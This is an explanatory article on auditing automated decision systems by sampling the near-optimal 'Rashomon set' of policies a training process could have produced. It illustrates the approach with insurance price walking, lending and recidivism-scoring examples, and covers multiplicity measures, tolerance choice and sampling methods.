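# Auditing an AI system by sampling the near-optimal policies it could have been given

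## The deployed policy and the alternatives it was chosen from

Many companies leave routine decisions, such as what to charge a customer or whether to grant a loan, to computer systems that nobody programmed rule by rule. The company specifies what it wants more of, usually something it can count, and software searches for a decision policy that increases it. An auditor checking the system for compliance normally examines only the policy the company deployed. But the search could usually have produced other policies about as good by the company's own measure. One proposal is for the auditor to examine a sample of those as well.

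In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that maps situations to actions. For example, a spam filter maps an email to "block" or "deliver", and a pricing strategy maps a customer to a quote. The *score* is the number the company wants to raise, such as accuracy, profit or reward. An *optimizer* is software that searches for a policy with a high score, and the *deployed policy* is the one the company puts into use. An *audit*, or compliance review, checks a system against rules that may not be part of the score, such as those in a statute, a regulator's handbook or the company's own code of conduct.

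### An insurer's pricing strategy

One example, used in *An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020), is an insurer whose AI system sets a price for each customer. Some price differences have legitimate reasons, but the insurer may also profit from exploiting a customer's unwillingness to shop around.

Real insurers work much like this. *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), a market study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, breaks the price of home or motor cover into expected claims, the firm's costs and a margin. Only one firm in the regulator's sample put the same margin on all its business. Most of the others used statistical models to predict how likely each customer was to accept a quote, renew at a higher price or buy add-ons, and set margins accordingly. Their pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 facts about the customer, some with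 no obvious bearing on risk, such as where the customer shops or which web browser they use.

Suppose an insurer's optimizer tries many strategies, and three have similar forecast profits (the figures are invented). An even-margin strategy treats nearly everyone alike and is forecast to make £10.00 million a year. An add-on strategy keeps basic cover cheap, earns its money on extras, and is forecast to make £9.98 million. A loyalty strategy identifies customers who do not shop around, raises their price at each renewal, and is forecast to make £10.02 million. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by 0.4%, which is probably less than the forecast error.

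The loyalty strategy is the realistic one. The FCA found that most firms in its sample raised margins at renewal year after year, a practice known as price walking, and that insurers often aimed the increases at people less likely to switch. It counted 6 million policyholders who paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion at the average price for their risk. Since 1 January 2022, UK rules have prohibited firms from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one, as Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. Huang, in *The Price of Loyalty*, counts about 20 US states that have moved since 2015 to ban pricing on customers' predicted behaviour, while Australia has done little so far. Whether a strategy is legal can therefore depend on the date and the jurisdiction, even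 when the formula for its expected profit stays the same.

### Where the alternatives come from

Some alternatives come from chance. A neural network starts training with random weights and receives its data in random order. A number called the *random seed* determines both, so changing it produces a different model. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers of medical images, 50 for each pairing of a dataset with a network design. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. In the main experiments, with two exceptions, no model's accuracy differed significantly from that of the best in its group. Yet models in the same group disagreed on individual cases, from about 1.2% of cases in the most consistent group (blood cells) to 50% in the least consistent (breast ultrasound).

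Failing to find a difference between models is weak evidence that they are equal, because the result depends on how many cases there are to test on. On the ultrasound images, models whose measured accuracy differed by up to 16% still counted as equal. Chance also affects training at several points. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) advises developers to record the random state separately for starting weights, data order and the noise that some training methods deliberately add, because one generic seed may not be enough to reconstruct a run.

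A single training run also produces alternatives. Developers check a model at intervals during training and keep the version, or *checkpoint*, that does best. *Sim+Real* (2026), a project on predicting physical systems, compared checkpoints after 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 updates and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out experimental data. The other three were also working models that could have been used. The researchers acknowledge that their selection rule favours experimental over simulated data, so the rule itself influenced which checkpoint they kept.

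The alternatives also include the settings a developer tries. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that monitor Google's Gemini models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Taking the best seed instead of the median one added 0.011 on average. The difference between designs was about ten times as large, with the best scoring 0.933 and the simplest 0.824. A reviewer looking for designs nearly as good as the best can ignore the simplest one, but should consider the two from an automated search that scored 0.930. According to *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity* (2025), little research has examined how much such settings change individual predictions.

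Data choices have the same effect earlier in the process. In *Data as a Lever* (2025), the choice of how to fill gaps in the records alone moved the share of people on whom near-equal models disagreed from 14% to 24%. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that collecting data involves randomness even when fitting the model does not, so an insurer that had happened to sample different customers last year would have a different strategy this year.

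All of these leave traces if the developer keeps records. The largest group of alternatives, the policies that the search never visited, leaves none. An optimizer tries only a tiny fraction of the possible policies. For neural networks, nobody can list the rest because, as Lockfisch and colleagues note, the number of places where training can settle grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A reviewer who wants to know about unvisited policies has to search for examples.

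### Three questions for a reviewer

A reviewer of the insurer's system could be asking any of three things:

- Does the deployed policy break a rule?
- Does the score reward breaking it?
- Was the choice among equally good policies reasonable?

Ordinary testing is well suited to detecting rule-breaking by the deployed policy. To check for price walking, an auditor can have the system quote a sample of renewing customers as if they were new, then compare those quotes with their renewal prices, without considering any alternative strategy. The results still need interpreting, because a suspicious gap may have another explanation. Chan and colleagues report that existing home insurance customers paid on average £95.38 more than new ones before the ban and £49.17 more after it. When FCA supervisors looked more closely at what individual firms charged, they generally found technical pricing errors,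 or reasons for the remaining difference that did not amount to discrimination.

Testing covers only the situations somebody thought to try. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) construct a deliberately hard case with *M* branches and *M* policies. All the policies have the same score, and each behaves distinctively on only one branch. An auditor who may query *n* situations identifies the deployed policy with probability at most (*n* + 1)/*M*, so with 1,000 branches, 499 queries give even odds at best. They add that a large number of near-optimal policies does not by itself make auditing hard, and that it can be easy when each query reveals a lot. Policies can also match in every situation tested so far and still work differently inside. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports a group of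 82 policies with identical behaviour in their environment, some of which relied on different features of it. Alternatives might suggest where to look, but the verdict would still have to be based on the deployed policy.

It is harder to tell from the deployed policy alone whether the score rewards rule-breaking. Suppose the insurer deployed the even-margin strategy and it passes every test. Exploiting loyal customers might lose money in this market because they notice and leave. Or it might be profitable, and the even-margin strategy was chosen because of a lucky forecast or a manager's preference. The test results would be the same in both cases. Reading the profit formula helps a little, since a formula with no term for fines is a warning sign, but how profitable the violation is depends on how customers behave. To find out, the reviewer has to compare the scores of policies that break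 the rule with those of policies that do not. Even if the reviewer only copies the deployed strategy, raises the renewal prices and reruns the forecast, that involves constructing an alternative.

The comparison can also show no difference. In that case the search favors neither violating policies nor compliant ones, and next year's retraining may produce the violation by accident. Beale and colleagues argue that this result is unlikely, and that violating policies tend to be concentrated near the top of the ranking.

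Whether the choice of policy was reasonable depends on the alternatives. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) gives the standard example, in which one model refuses a loan that another, equally accurate, would have granted. The applicant can fairly ask why the lender used the first. "It had the best score" is a decent answer only when the difference is real. Lockfisch and colleagues found that the model on which they had tuned their settings was no better than its 49 siblings, and that a high score on validation data was a poor predictor of the score on test data. If several policies tie, the company gives up nothing by choosing the one that treats people better, so a reviewer might press the company on its choice.

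Comparing a deployed model with its alternatives can also show that its excellent fairness score was only the best of fifty by chance. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reviews findings that measures of fairness between groups vary substantially from one training run to the next, and that design and evaluation choices can give one model very different fairness scores. A company could therefore choose the training run or evaluation method that gives the most favorable score.

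### From Breiman to the regulators

The observation that many models fit equally well is older than modern AI. The statistician Leo Breiman gave it its usual name, the "Rashomon Effect", in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but tell very different stories. His simplest case is a linear regression that may use any five of 30 variables. This gives about 140,000 candidate equations, many of which typically fit within 1% of the best. Only one variable appears in more than one of the three equations he printed as examples. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Removing 2–3% of the data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same error.

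Breiman was worried about explanation. An analyst who reports which variables matter is describing one equation out of many. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the analyst therefore cannot determine which model generated the data. Breiman was not writing about how the models would affect people.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. They argue that if the process selects only for that performance, its choice among those models is arbitrary. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily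 pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and accuracy on the standard test barely predicted which models would do well. On brightened images it was only 0.3 points, so how much the models differed depended on how the images were altered.

The differences among ten of their models for diagnosing skin conditions are closer to a compliance matter. The same training process produced all ten, but some had larger gaps in accuracy between skin types than others. The evidence is thin, because sampling noise could explain the spread for most of the skin types they checked, and they call the result for the exception exploratory.

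At about the same time, Nicholas Beale and three colleagues, working from the statistics of extreme values, also suggested that regulators should use the alternatives. Beale presented early versions at seminars in China and at the Bank of England in March and April 2019, and a preprint followed in November (Beale and colleagues, 2019). They advise regulators and risk managers to draw a large sample of the strategies open to the system, rank them by apparent return, and have people inspect the few at the top, since checking the whole sample by hand may cost too much. Anthony Davison, one of the four, says in *Ethics and AI*, an account of the work from his university, EPFL, that this should show where problems are likely to arise and how to modify the search. The four did not offer a bad strategy found this way as evidence against the one in use.

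The general proposal covers more than the top few policies. The reviewer defines which policies count as near-optimal, samples from them, runs each sampled policy through the tests the deployed policy must pass, and reports the results side by side. The argument for this is that a review might catch a score that rewards violations before the violations reach a customer. The argument against it is that the company deployed none of these policies, so no customer has ever paid a price set by one.

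## What counts as a near-optimal policy

Before sampling the alternatives, a reviewer needs a rule for deciding which policies qualify. The standard rule starts from the best score in some class of policies, or from the score of a reference policy such as the deployed one, and admits every policy that comes close enough. Write *S*(π) for the score of policy π on a stated dataset, *S*\* for the best score in the class, and ε for the *tolerance*, which is how far below the best a policy may fall. The *near-optimal set* then contains every policy π in the class for which

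*S*(π) ≥ *S*\* − ε.

Many papers call the set of near-optimal policies the Rashomon set, after Breiman's term. The definition leaves open the class of policies, the score, the data and the tolerance. If an auditor and a company make these choices differently, they can get very different sets from the same system.

### Class, score, data and tolerance

The choice of model class alone can change the measured disagreement between near-optimal models fourfold. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) predicted which criminal defendants would be rearrested. They first trained 1,100 linear models with one standard method, varying only two settings. Among the models in that pool that performed almost equally well, the choice of model affected the prediction for 10% of people. When they instead searched all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the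 best, it affected the prediction for 44%. They conclude that training a pool of models can detect disagreement but cannot rule it out.

The right class of policies depends on the question. A reviewer who wants to know what next year's retraining might produce would want the policies that the company's own pipeline can produce, one of the options Shihab and colleagues list. That class is too narrow for checking whether the company overlooked a better policy.

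Whether a model is near-optimal depends on which score is used. Developers often train on a smooth substitute for the score the company cares about, because software can improve the substitute in small steps. A model near the best on the substitute may not be near the best on the company's score. Marx and colleagues warn that confusing the two can make disagreement between models look larger or smaller than it is. The insurer has a similar choice between next year's profit and profit over the whole time a customer stays.

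Whether two models count as equally good can depend on the data used to compare them. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) considers organisations that train a model together without pooling their records. In its example, three clients hold 1,000, 500 and 500 cases. Two models differ in accuracy by 0.1 points on each of the first two clients' data and by 0.3 points on the third's. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, the models are equivalent on the weighted average difference of 0.15 points, but not on the third client's data. An insurer's national average could also hide a region where one strategy does clearly worse. Haghighat and colleagues build on the related observation that if two good models disagree substantially across a group of cases, at least one must be doing worse there than it could.

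A reviewer can compare the members of a set of near-optimal policies on different data from those used to define the set. *Data as a Lever* defines the set using training data and compares its members on test data.

The tolerance can be absolute or relative. For the insurer, whose best forecast was £10.02 million, an absolute tolerance of £20,000 admits the even-margin strategy (£10.00 million) but excludes the add-on strategy (£9.98 million). A relative tolerance of 0.4%, or £40,080, barely admits both. The size of a relative tolerance also depends on how the score is expressed. One percent of an 80% accuracy is 0.8 percentage points, but one percent of the corresponding 20% error rate is 0.2 percentage points.

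A small change in tolerance can greatly change the number of near-optimal models. In the setting of *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), that number is *B* to the power *N*, where *N* is the number of yes-or-no decisions and *B* rises from 1 at zero tolerance towards 2 as the tolerance grows. With 100 decisions, a base of 1.1 gives about 14,000 models and a base of 1.2 gives about 83 million. Marx and colleagues plot their results for every tolerance so that readers can see how much the results depend on that choice. In US lending, how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model is in dispute.

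### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues proposed two measures of how much the members of the set disagree with the deployed model:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose decision at least one member would change.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that any single member would change.

Suppose a lender has deployed model A, and models B and C are the only other members of the near-optimal set. The table shows their decisions on ten invented applicants.

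| Applicant | Would repay? | Model A (deployed) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 4 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 5 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 6 | Yes | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 7 | No | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 8 | No | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
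| 9 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 10 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model approves six people and is right about eight, so even a tolerance of zero admits all three. Switching from A to B changes four decisions (applicants 3, 6, 7 and 8), and switching from A to C changes two (7 and 9). The larger change gives a discrepancy of 40%. Five people would get another decision from B or C, so ambiguity is 50%. Applicant 6, who would have repaid, was refused only because the lender chose A or C over B.

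The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. They can give different yes-or-no answers only where one of them is wrong, so they cannot have more disagreements than combined errors. If the deployed model has error rate *R*, any other member of the near-optimal set has an error rate of at most *R* + ε, so discrepancy is at most 2*R* + ε. Models A and B disagree as often as their error rates allow, because each has an error rate of 20% and they never make the same mistake.

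Real models usually share many mistakes. In the rearrest data, the best linear model was wrong about a third of the time, which would allow a discrepancy of 66% at a tolerance of one point, but Marx and colleagues measured a discrepancy of 17% and the ambiguity of 44%. Across their eight datasets, ambiguity at that tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. It could also differ by race. In a dataset on violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white ones.

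Both measures describe a worst case, and a single unusual model in the set can raise either of them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that what matters is how much the models' predictions overlap, and that even a large set may disagree much less than worst-case analysis suggests. One remedy is to report disagreement for each person, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) proposes for companies subject to the EU's AI law. In the table, both alternatives would reverse applicant 7's approval, but only one would reverse applicant 3's. For models that output a risk estimate, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a person only if their estimate changes by at least a stated amount.

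A reviewer can use ambiguity and discrepancy to see how much the choice of model matters, but still has to run the compliance tests because neither measure counts violations. A model in the set could change half of all decisions without breaking a rule, or change one in a thousand and break the law each time.

### Test noise and the smallest useful tolerance

A measured score is an estimate. If a model gets 80% of 2,000 test cases right, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Another 2,000 cases from the same population could easily give 79% or 81%. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, which models got into the set would depend largely on chance.

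The relevant error is that of the *difference* between two models, and it depends on how the reviewer tests them. If each model has its own 2,000 cases, the errors combine to about 1.26 points, and a 95% interval extends 2.5 points either way. Testing both on the same cases is more precise because some cases are hard for every model. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores together and has less effect on the gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons generally, as a gain in precision that costs nothing. In symbols,

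Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

where the covariance, the last term, is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. Suppose two equally accurate models differ on 10% of the 2,000 cases, with one right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.10 / 2,000), or 0.7 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.4 points either way. A tolerance much below that would claim more precision than the test can deliver. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases.

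The gain from pairing varies in practice. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared image classifiers' results on the same images before and after alteration. Pairing cut the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% in the most extreme condition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can reconstruct a paired comparison from two average scores, so an auditor would need each model's result on each case.

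Comparing many models is harder than comparing two. A set of 100 models has 4,950 pairs, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes reliable comparison of more than two models at once as an open statistical problem. The best measured score out of 100 is also likely to be partly luck, so using it as the benchmark sets too strict a standard for the other models.

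Noise sets a lower limit on the tolerance, but it is a poor reason to choose a wide one, because almost any two models look equal on a small enough test. Marx and colleagues suggest a tolerance just wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment. A developer can estimate this tolerance from confidence intervals.

### Flagging unstable decisions

Disagreement among near-optimal models can also help identify which of the deployed system's decisions need a second look. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) developed a score for this purpose in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They average the probabilities that several near-optimal models give for a case and measure how far the average is from 50%. They then subtract the average change in the models' probabilities when the input is slightly perturbed. For example,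 if three models give 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 80%, which is 30 points from 50%. If small perturbations change the probabilities by 5 points on average, the consistency score is 25 points. Cases that score below a chosen threshold go to a person.

In the main example, the models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The researchers trained many copies from different random seeds and kept 100 whose error was within three points of the lowest. They then drew 500 groups of each size from 1 to 30 models and checked how many wrong predictions escaped review. The share was about 40% with one model, 25% with three, and 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models. Using more models also sent more correct predictions to a person for review.

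These results suggest that a modest sample can stand in for a larger one for this purpose. But the 100 models were themselves a sample, all from one training recipe. If the training data had led every model to make the same mistake, they would have agreed on it, and Banerjee and colleagues stress that agreement does not imply correctness. The test set was also small, with 408 cases. At an error rate of about 17%, a three-point tolerance is less than two standard errors of a single model's score. Averaging is also better for finding doubtful decisions than for finding violations, because one model that breaks the rules barely changes the average if the other 99 comply.

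### Policies that make a series of decisions

A credit model makes one decision per applicant, but an insurer quotes the same customer every year, and each price affects whether the customer renews. For such problems, the usual score is *expected return*, the average total reward a policy earns over time, with later rewards counting for less. The definition of the near-optimal set is the same, with expected return as the score.

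To compare behaviour, Shihab and colleagues use the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a state *s* and an action *a*, it is

*d*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(*sₜ* = *s*, *aₜ* = *a*),

where *t* counts the steps from zero, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes all the entries add up to 1. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that action in that state, and adding up, gives the policy's return on a per-step scale.

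Suppose γ is 0.9 and a customer never leaves. The first year then has a weight of 0.1, and all later years together have a weight of 0.9. One policy charges everyone the same price and makes £50 a year from the customer. Another gives new customers a discount, so it makes £5 in the first year and £55 in every later year. Its return is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 55, also £50. The two policies have the same return, but their occupancy measures do not overlap. The first puts all its weight on the standard price, while the second puts 0.9 on the higher renewal prices that UK rules prohibit.

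The occupancy measure contains no information about situations a policy never reaches. Two policies can therefore match in every situation that arises today and differ in one that arises next year. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* studies such cases, and uses "Rashomon effect" in a narrower sense than most papers. It requires policies to behave identically and differ only internally (for example, in which inputs influence them most), so the two pricing policies above would not qualify.

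The experiment used a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The researchers computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each from a different random seed. Because the simulation is small, software could work out everything each network might do without relying on trial runs. The networks fell into ten groups by behaviour. The largest group, the 82 networks mentioned earlier, always completed the five jobs. The other 18 sometimes or always failed.

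The researchers then took five policies that behaved identically but ranked the inputs differently, and gave them more jobs. With six jobs, three still always succeeded, and the other two succeeded 87.5% and 50% of the time. With seven, one always succeeded, two succeeded 94% and 18% of the time, and two never did. With nine, all five always failed, although the original optimal policy still always succeeded. The example is small, and the networks learned by imitation rather than from a reward, but it shows that even a complete check of behaviour under today's conditions may not predict which policy will fail when conditions change.

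### Requiring several scores at once

Companies rarely care about only one measure. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) defines the set by a list of measures, each with its own threshold, and a model has to be close enough on all of them. Adding a measure can remove policies from the set but never add any. If the insurer also required strategies to keep nearly as many customers as the best one, the loyalty strategy might no longer qualify.

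How much the set shrinks depends on the measure. Marx and colleagues tried to break ties in the rearrest data by choosing the model with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-American defendants and others, but 102 models were within one percentage point of the best on that criterion too. By contrast, Heilmann and colleagues required retrained models to match a baseline's accuracy separately for at least 90% of 20 clients. In an income-prediction task, none of their 400 candidates qualified, even at a tolerance of four points.

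Shihab and colleagues counted exactly 252 equally short routes between opposite corners of a six-by-six grid. They then added a penalty for departing from a chosen reference route. When the penalty required a route to share at least half its moves with the reference, 16 routes remained. Requiring 80% left two, and a stricter penalty left only the reference. The method works only if someone already has a reference policy they trust.

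In a compliance review, the criteria for near-optimality should not include the rule under review. If a policy must obey the ban on price walking to count as near-optimal, no policy in the set will break it, and the reviewer can't learn whether breaking it improves the company's score. The reviewer would therefore define the set by the measures the company actually optimizes, then apply the legal tests to the policies in it.

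## How to draw a sample of alternatives

A near-optimal set is a collection of policies without probabilities, so "the distribution of alternatives" is undefined until someone decides how likely each policy is to be sampled. Those probabilities make up the *sampling distribution*, and the choice of distribution can completely change an audit's result.

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 near-optimal pricing strategies, and 20 of them (2%) break the ban on price walking. Suppose also that training starts from last year's prices, which rose at renewal, so 30% of training runs end on one of those 20. Two auditors could then correctly report a *violation share* (the fraction of policies that commit violations) of 2% and 30%, if the first sampled all the strategies with equal probability and the second sampled by repeating the training.

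### Four sampling distributions

Under a *uniform* distribution, every policy in the set has the same probability, so 2% of draws are violators. This measures how much freedom the score leaves. But the result depends on what counts as one policy. Many settings of a neural network's weights can produce identical prices, and an auditor who counts each setting separately gives those prices more probability than one who counts each price list once.

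The second distribution is the one produced by *the company's own training*. The auditor samples from it by rerunning the training and seeing which policy results. In the example, the result is a violator 30% of the time. This distribution is the natural choice for predicting what next year's retraining might produce.

A *score-weighted* distribution favors policies with higher scores. One standard formula gives policy π a weight proportional to exp(*S*(π)/τ), where a lower "temperature" τ makes the preference stronger. Suppose each violating strategy has a forecast profit £20,000 higher than each compliant one. With τ at £10,000, a violating strategy gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a compliant one, and 13% of draws are violators. With τ at £5,000, 53% are. Inspecting only the top-ranked strategies, as Beale and colleagues recommend, is the extreme case of this preference.

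In a *deliberate search for extremes*, software looks for the near-optimal policy that behaves worst (or best) on some measure, such as its steepest renewal increase. Finding one proves that such a policy exists but doesn't show how common such policies are.

| Sampling distribution | Chance that one draw is a violator | Chance that ten draws include no violator |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2% | 82% |
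| Score-weighted, τ = £10,000 | 13% | 25% |
| The company's own training | 30% | 3% |
| Deliberate search | No probability | No probability |

The opposite mismatch is also possible, where violators make up 30% of the set but training almost never reaches them. A violation share therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the sampling distribution.

### Listing every member

For some simple classes of model, software can list the whole near-optimal set. The best-developed case is the sparse decision tree, which reaches each decision through a short chain of yes-or-no questions. With 20 features and trees up to four questions deep, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees, so the software has to rule out most of them without examining them individually.

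*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast way to do this. It scores a tree by counting its errors and adding a penalty for each endpoint, and the tolerance sets a limit on that score. The algorithm tries each feature as the first question, which splits the records into two groups. It quickly builds one good tree for each group and adds their scores. If the sum exceeds the limit, the algorithm discards every tree that starts with that question. Otherwise it repeats the process inside each group, subtracting the other group's score from the limit.

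The quick trees can also make the algorithm abandon a question too early, when a slower search might have found a tree that fit the budget. On 22 datasets for which an exact list was available, the algorithm found at least 98% of the set on average, and usually all of it. That's good enough for most purposes, although the trees it misses could in principle be the only ones that break a rule.

The algorithm's main advantage is speed. On data about 5,000 customers with 472 yes-or-no features, it took 35 seconds and used under 300 megabytes of memory. One exact method, SORTeD, took about 34 hours and used 22 gigabytes, and another, TreeFARMS, didn't finish within limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes.

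With a complete list, an auditor can test every tree and report the exact share in violation under any weighting. But the list covers only the chosen class, which in the main experiments meant trees up to five questions deep. If the insurer prices with a neural network, the list contains none of the networks the insurer might have deployed.

### Sampling without training

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* takes a more abstract approach, in which a model is nothing more than a list of yes-or-no decisions about *N* people. If person *i* has probability *p* of a positive outcome, the most accurate model decides "yes" whenever *p* is above 0.5. Reversing one decision lowers the model's expected accuracy by *w*/*N*, where

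*w* = |2*p* − 1|.

For someone with a 60% chance of repaying a loan, a "yes" is right 60% of the time and a "no" 40%, so *w*, the difference, is 0.2. A list of decisions belongs to the near-optimal set if the *w* values of its reversals add up to at most *N*ε.

Lists chosen at random almost never qualify, so the researchers use *Gibbs sampling*, which changes one decision at a time. The procedure starts from the most accurate model and visits the people in random order. If reversing a person's decision would stay within the budget, the procedure tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse it. Otherwise, it leaves the decision unchanged. The researchers made 10,000 passes through the data, discarded the first 500 and kept the result of every tenth pass after that. This gave them 950 models drawn approximately uniformly from the set.

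For large *N* they also derive the share of models in the set that reverse a given person's decision:

*q*(*w*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*Cw*)),

where *C* depends on the tolerance and on how certain the outcomes are. If *w* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is two percentage points, *C* is about 6.4. A person with a 60% chance of repaying then gets the opposite decision from about 22% of the models, and a person with a 90% chance from about 0.6%. The formula lets an auditor average many measures over the entire set without drawing any models at all.

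These calculations take little compute, but they need each person's true probability, which in practice somebody has to estimate. They also cover every possible list of decisions, including many that no ordinary training would produce. There are far more ways to reverse many decisions than to reverse a few, so almost every member of a large set is at the edge of the tolerance. For comparison, the researchers trained 1,000 linear models per dataset with randomly varied settings. Those that qualified used on average about 40%, 15% and 2% of the tolerance on the three datasets. A uniform draw is therefore typically less accurate than a model a company would actually train.

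### Retraining and perturbing

The most common approach, according to Heilmann and colleagues, is to train models from scratch with different random starting weights, rejecting any outside the tolerance, until there are enough. Each accepted model requires at least one training run, which is practical for a small credit model but may be impractical for a very large one.

The sample also depends on which source of randomness the auditor varies. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the data order or the dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). On tabular data, varying the starting weights tended to put the fewest networks within the tolerance, but those networks often disagreed the most. Varying the data order gave larger sets whose members agreed more. An auditor who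 varied only the data order could therefore collect a large sample and still underestimate how much the alternatives differ.

In the same experiments, the estimates became more precise only slowly as the number of networks grew. The typical standard error for the share of trained networks that fell within the tolerance was 9.7 percentage points with 10 networks, 4.6 with 50 and 3.2 with 100.

Retraining can only find policies that the training process tends to reach. Heile and colleagues report that in two earlier studies of decision trees, retraining on resampled data missed many members of the full set. To predict the company's next model, an auditor also has to repeat the company's process for choosing which trained model to deploy, because a company that trains 20 models and deploys the best draws from a different distribution than one that deploys the first.

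The auditor can also perturb an existing model. Applying dropout after training switches off random parts of the network, so each random pattern gives a slightly different network, and the auditor keeps the ones that still score well. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports that this takes much less computation than retraining or deliberately adjusting the weights to change predictions. But every network sampled this way is a variation on the same original. If the original charges everyone an even margin, small perturbations may never produce a strategy that exploits loyal customers, even if a fresh training run would.

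### Searching for the fairest model

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates methods that list a near-optimal set from those that find its extremes without listing it. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* used the second kind to find the fairest model in the set, and compared it with random ones. The data covered 1,000 credit applicants in Germany, 46,443 people in an income dataset, and 184,308 people in a hospital-stay dataset. The researchers mainly measured unfairness as the gap in rates of positive predictions between women and men in the first two datasets, and between people over and under 60 in the third.

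The search is simple for this measure because each reversal that narrows the gap does so by a fixed amount, which depends only on the size of the person's group. The software ranks the candidate reversals in each group by how much they would reduce accuracy, and works out how many to take from each group, starting with those that reduce it least. It stops when the gap closes or the loss of accuracy reaches the tolerance.

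On the credit and hospital data, the fairest model closed the gap completely and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On the income data, closing the gap reduced accuracy by slightly more than two points. Random members of the set did not come close to these results.

Taking the fairest of several random draws gave mixed results. On the credit data, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest 2.5% of random models had a gap at least 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. The researchers suggest that a company could achieve this reduction by taking the fairest of 40 draws. But 40 draws have only about a 64% chance of including at least one model from the fairest 2.5%, and a 95% chance requires 119 draws. On the hospital data, uniform draws did little to reduce the gap, and the trained linear models reduced it more.

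The fairest model is also unusual in other ways. With a tolerance of 0.4 points on the credit data, it reversed decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, compared with 6.2% and 5.1% for random models. Finding an extreme model can prove that a less discriminatory model exists, but its decisions are a poor guide to those of the other models in the set.

### Scoring prisoners in Catalonia

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* applied such a search to RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. The researchers assembled data on 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, with 43 facts about each person and a record of whether they returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

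Each model was a points system with whole-number weights. The researchers used a general-purpose optimizer to search for an accurate system, then ran it again to search for one with similar accuracy and the smallest gap in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They repeated this from ten random seeds, allowing four hours for each first search and two hours for each second search at each of five tolerances, or 140 hours in all. The optimizer never proved that it had found the best possible system, although most of the improvement came within the first half hour.

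At a tolerance of one percentage point, the search cut the largest gap in error rates to about five points on the test data. It also produced 78 systems nearly as fair as the best one found. Their weights varied widely, but two systems picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. At the first-stage systems' error rate of about 35%, agreement could in theory have been as low as 54%.

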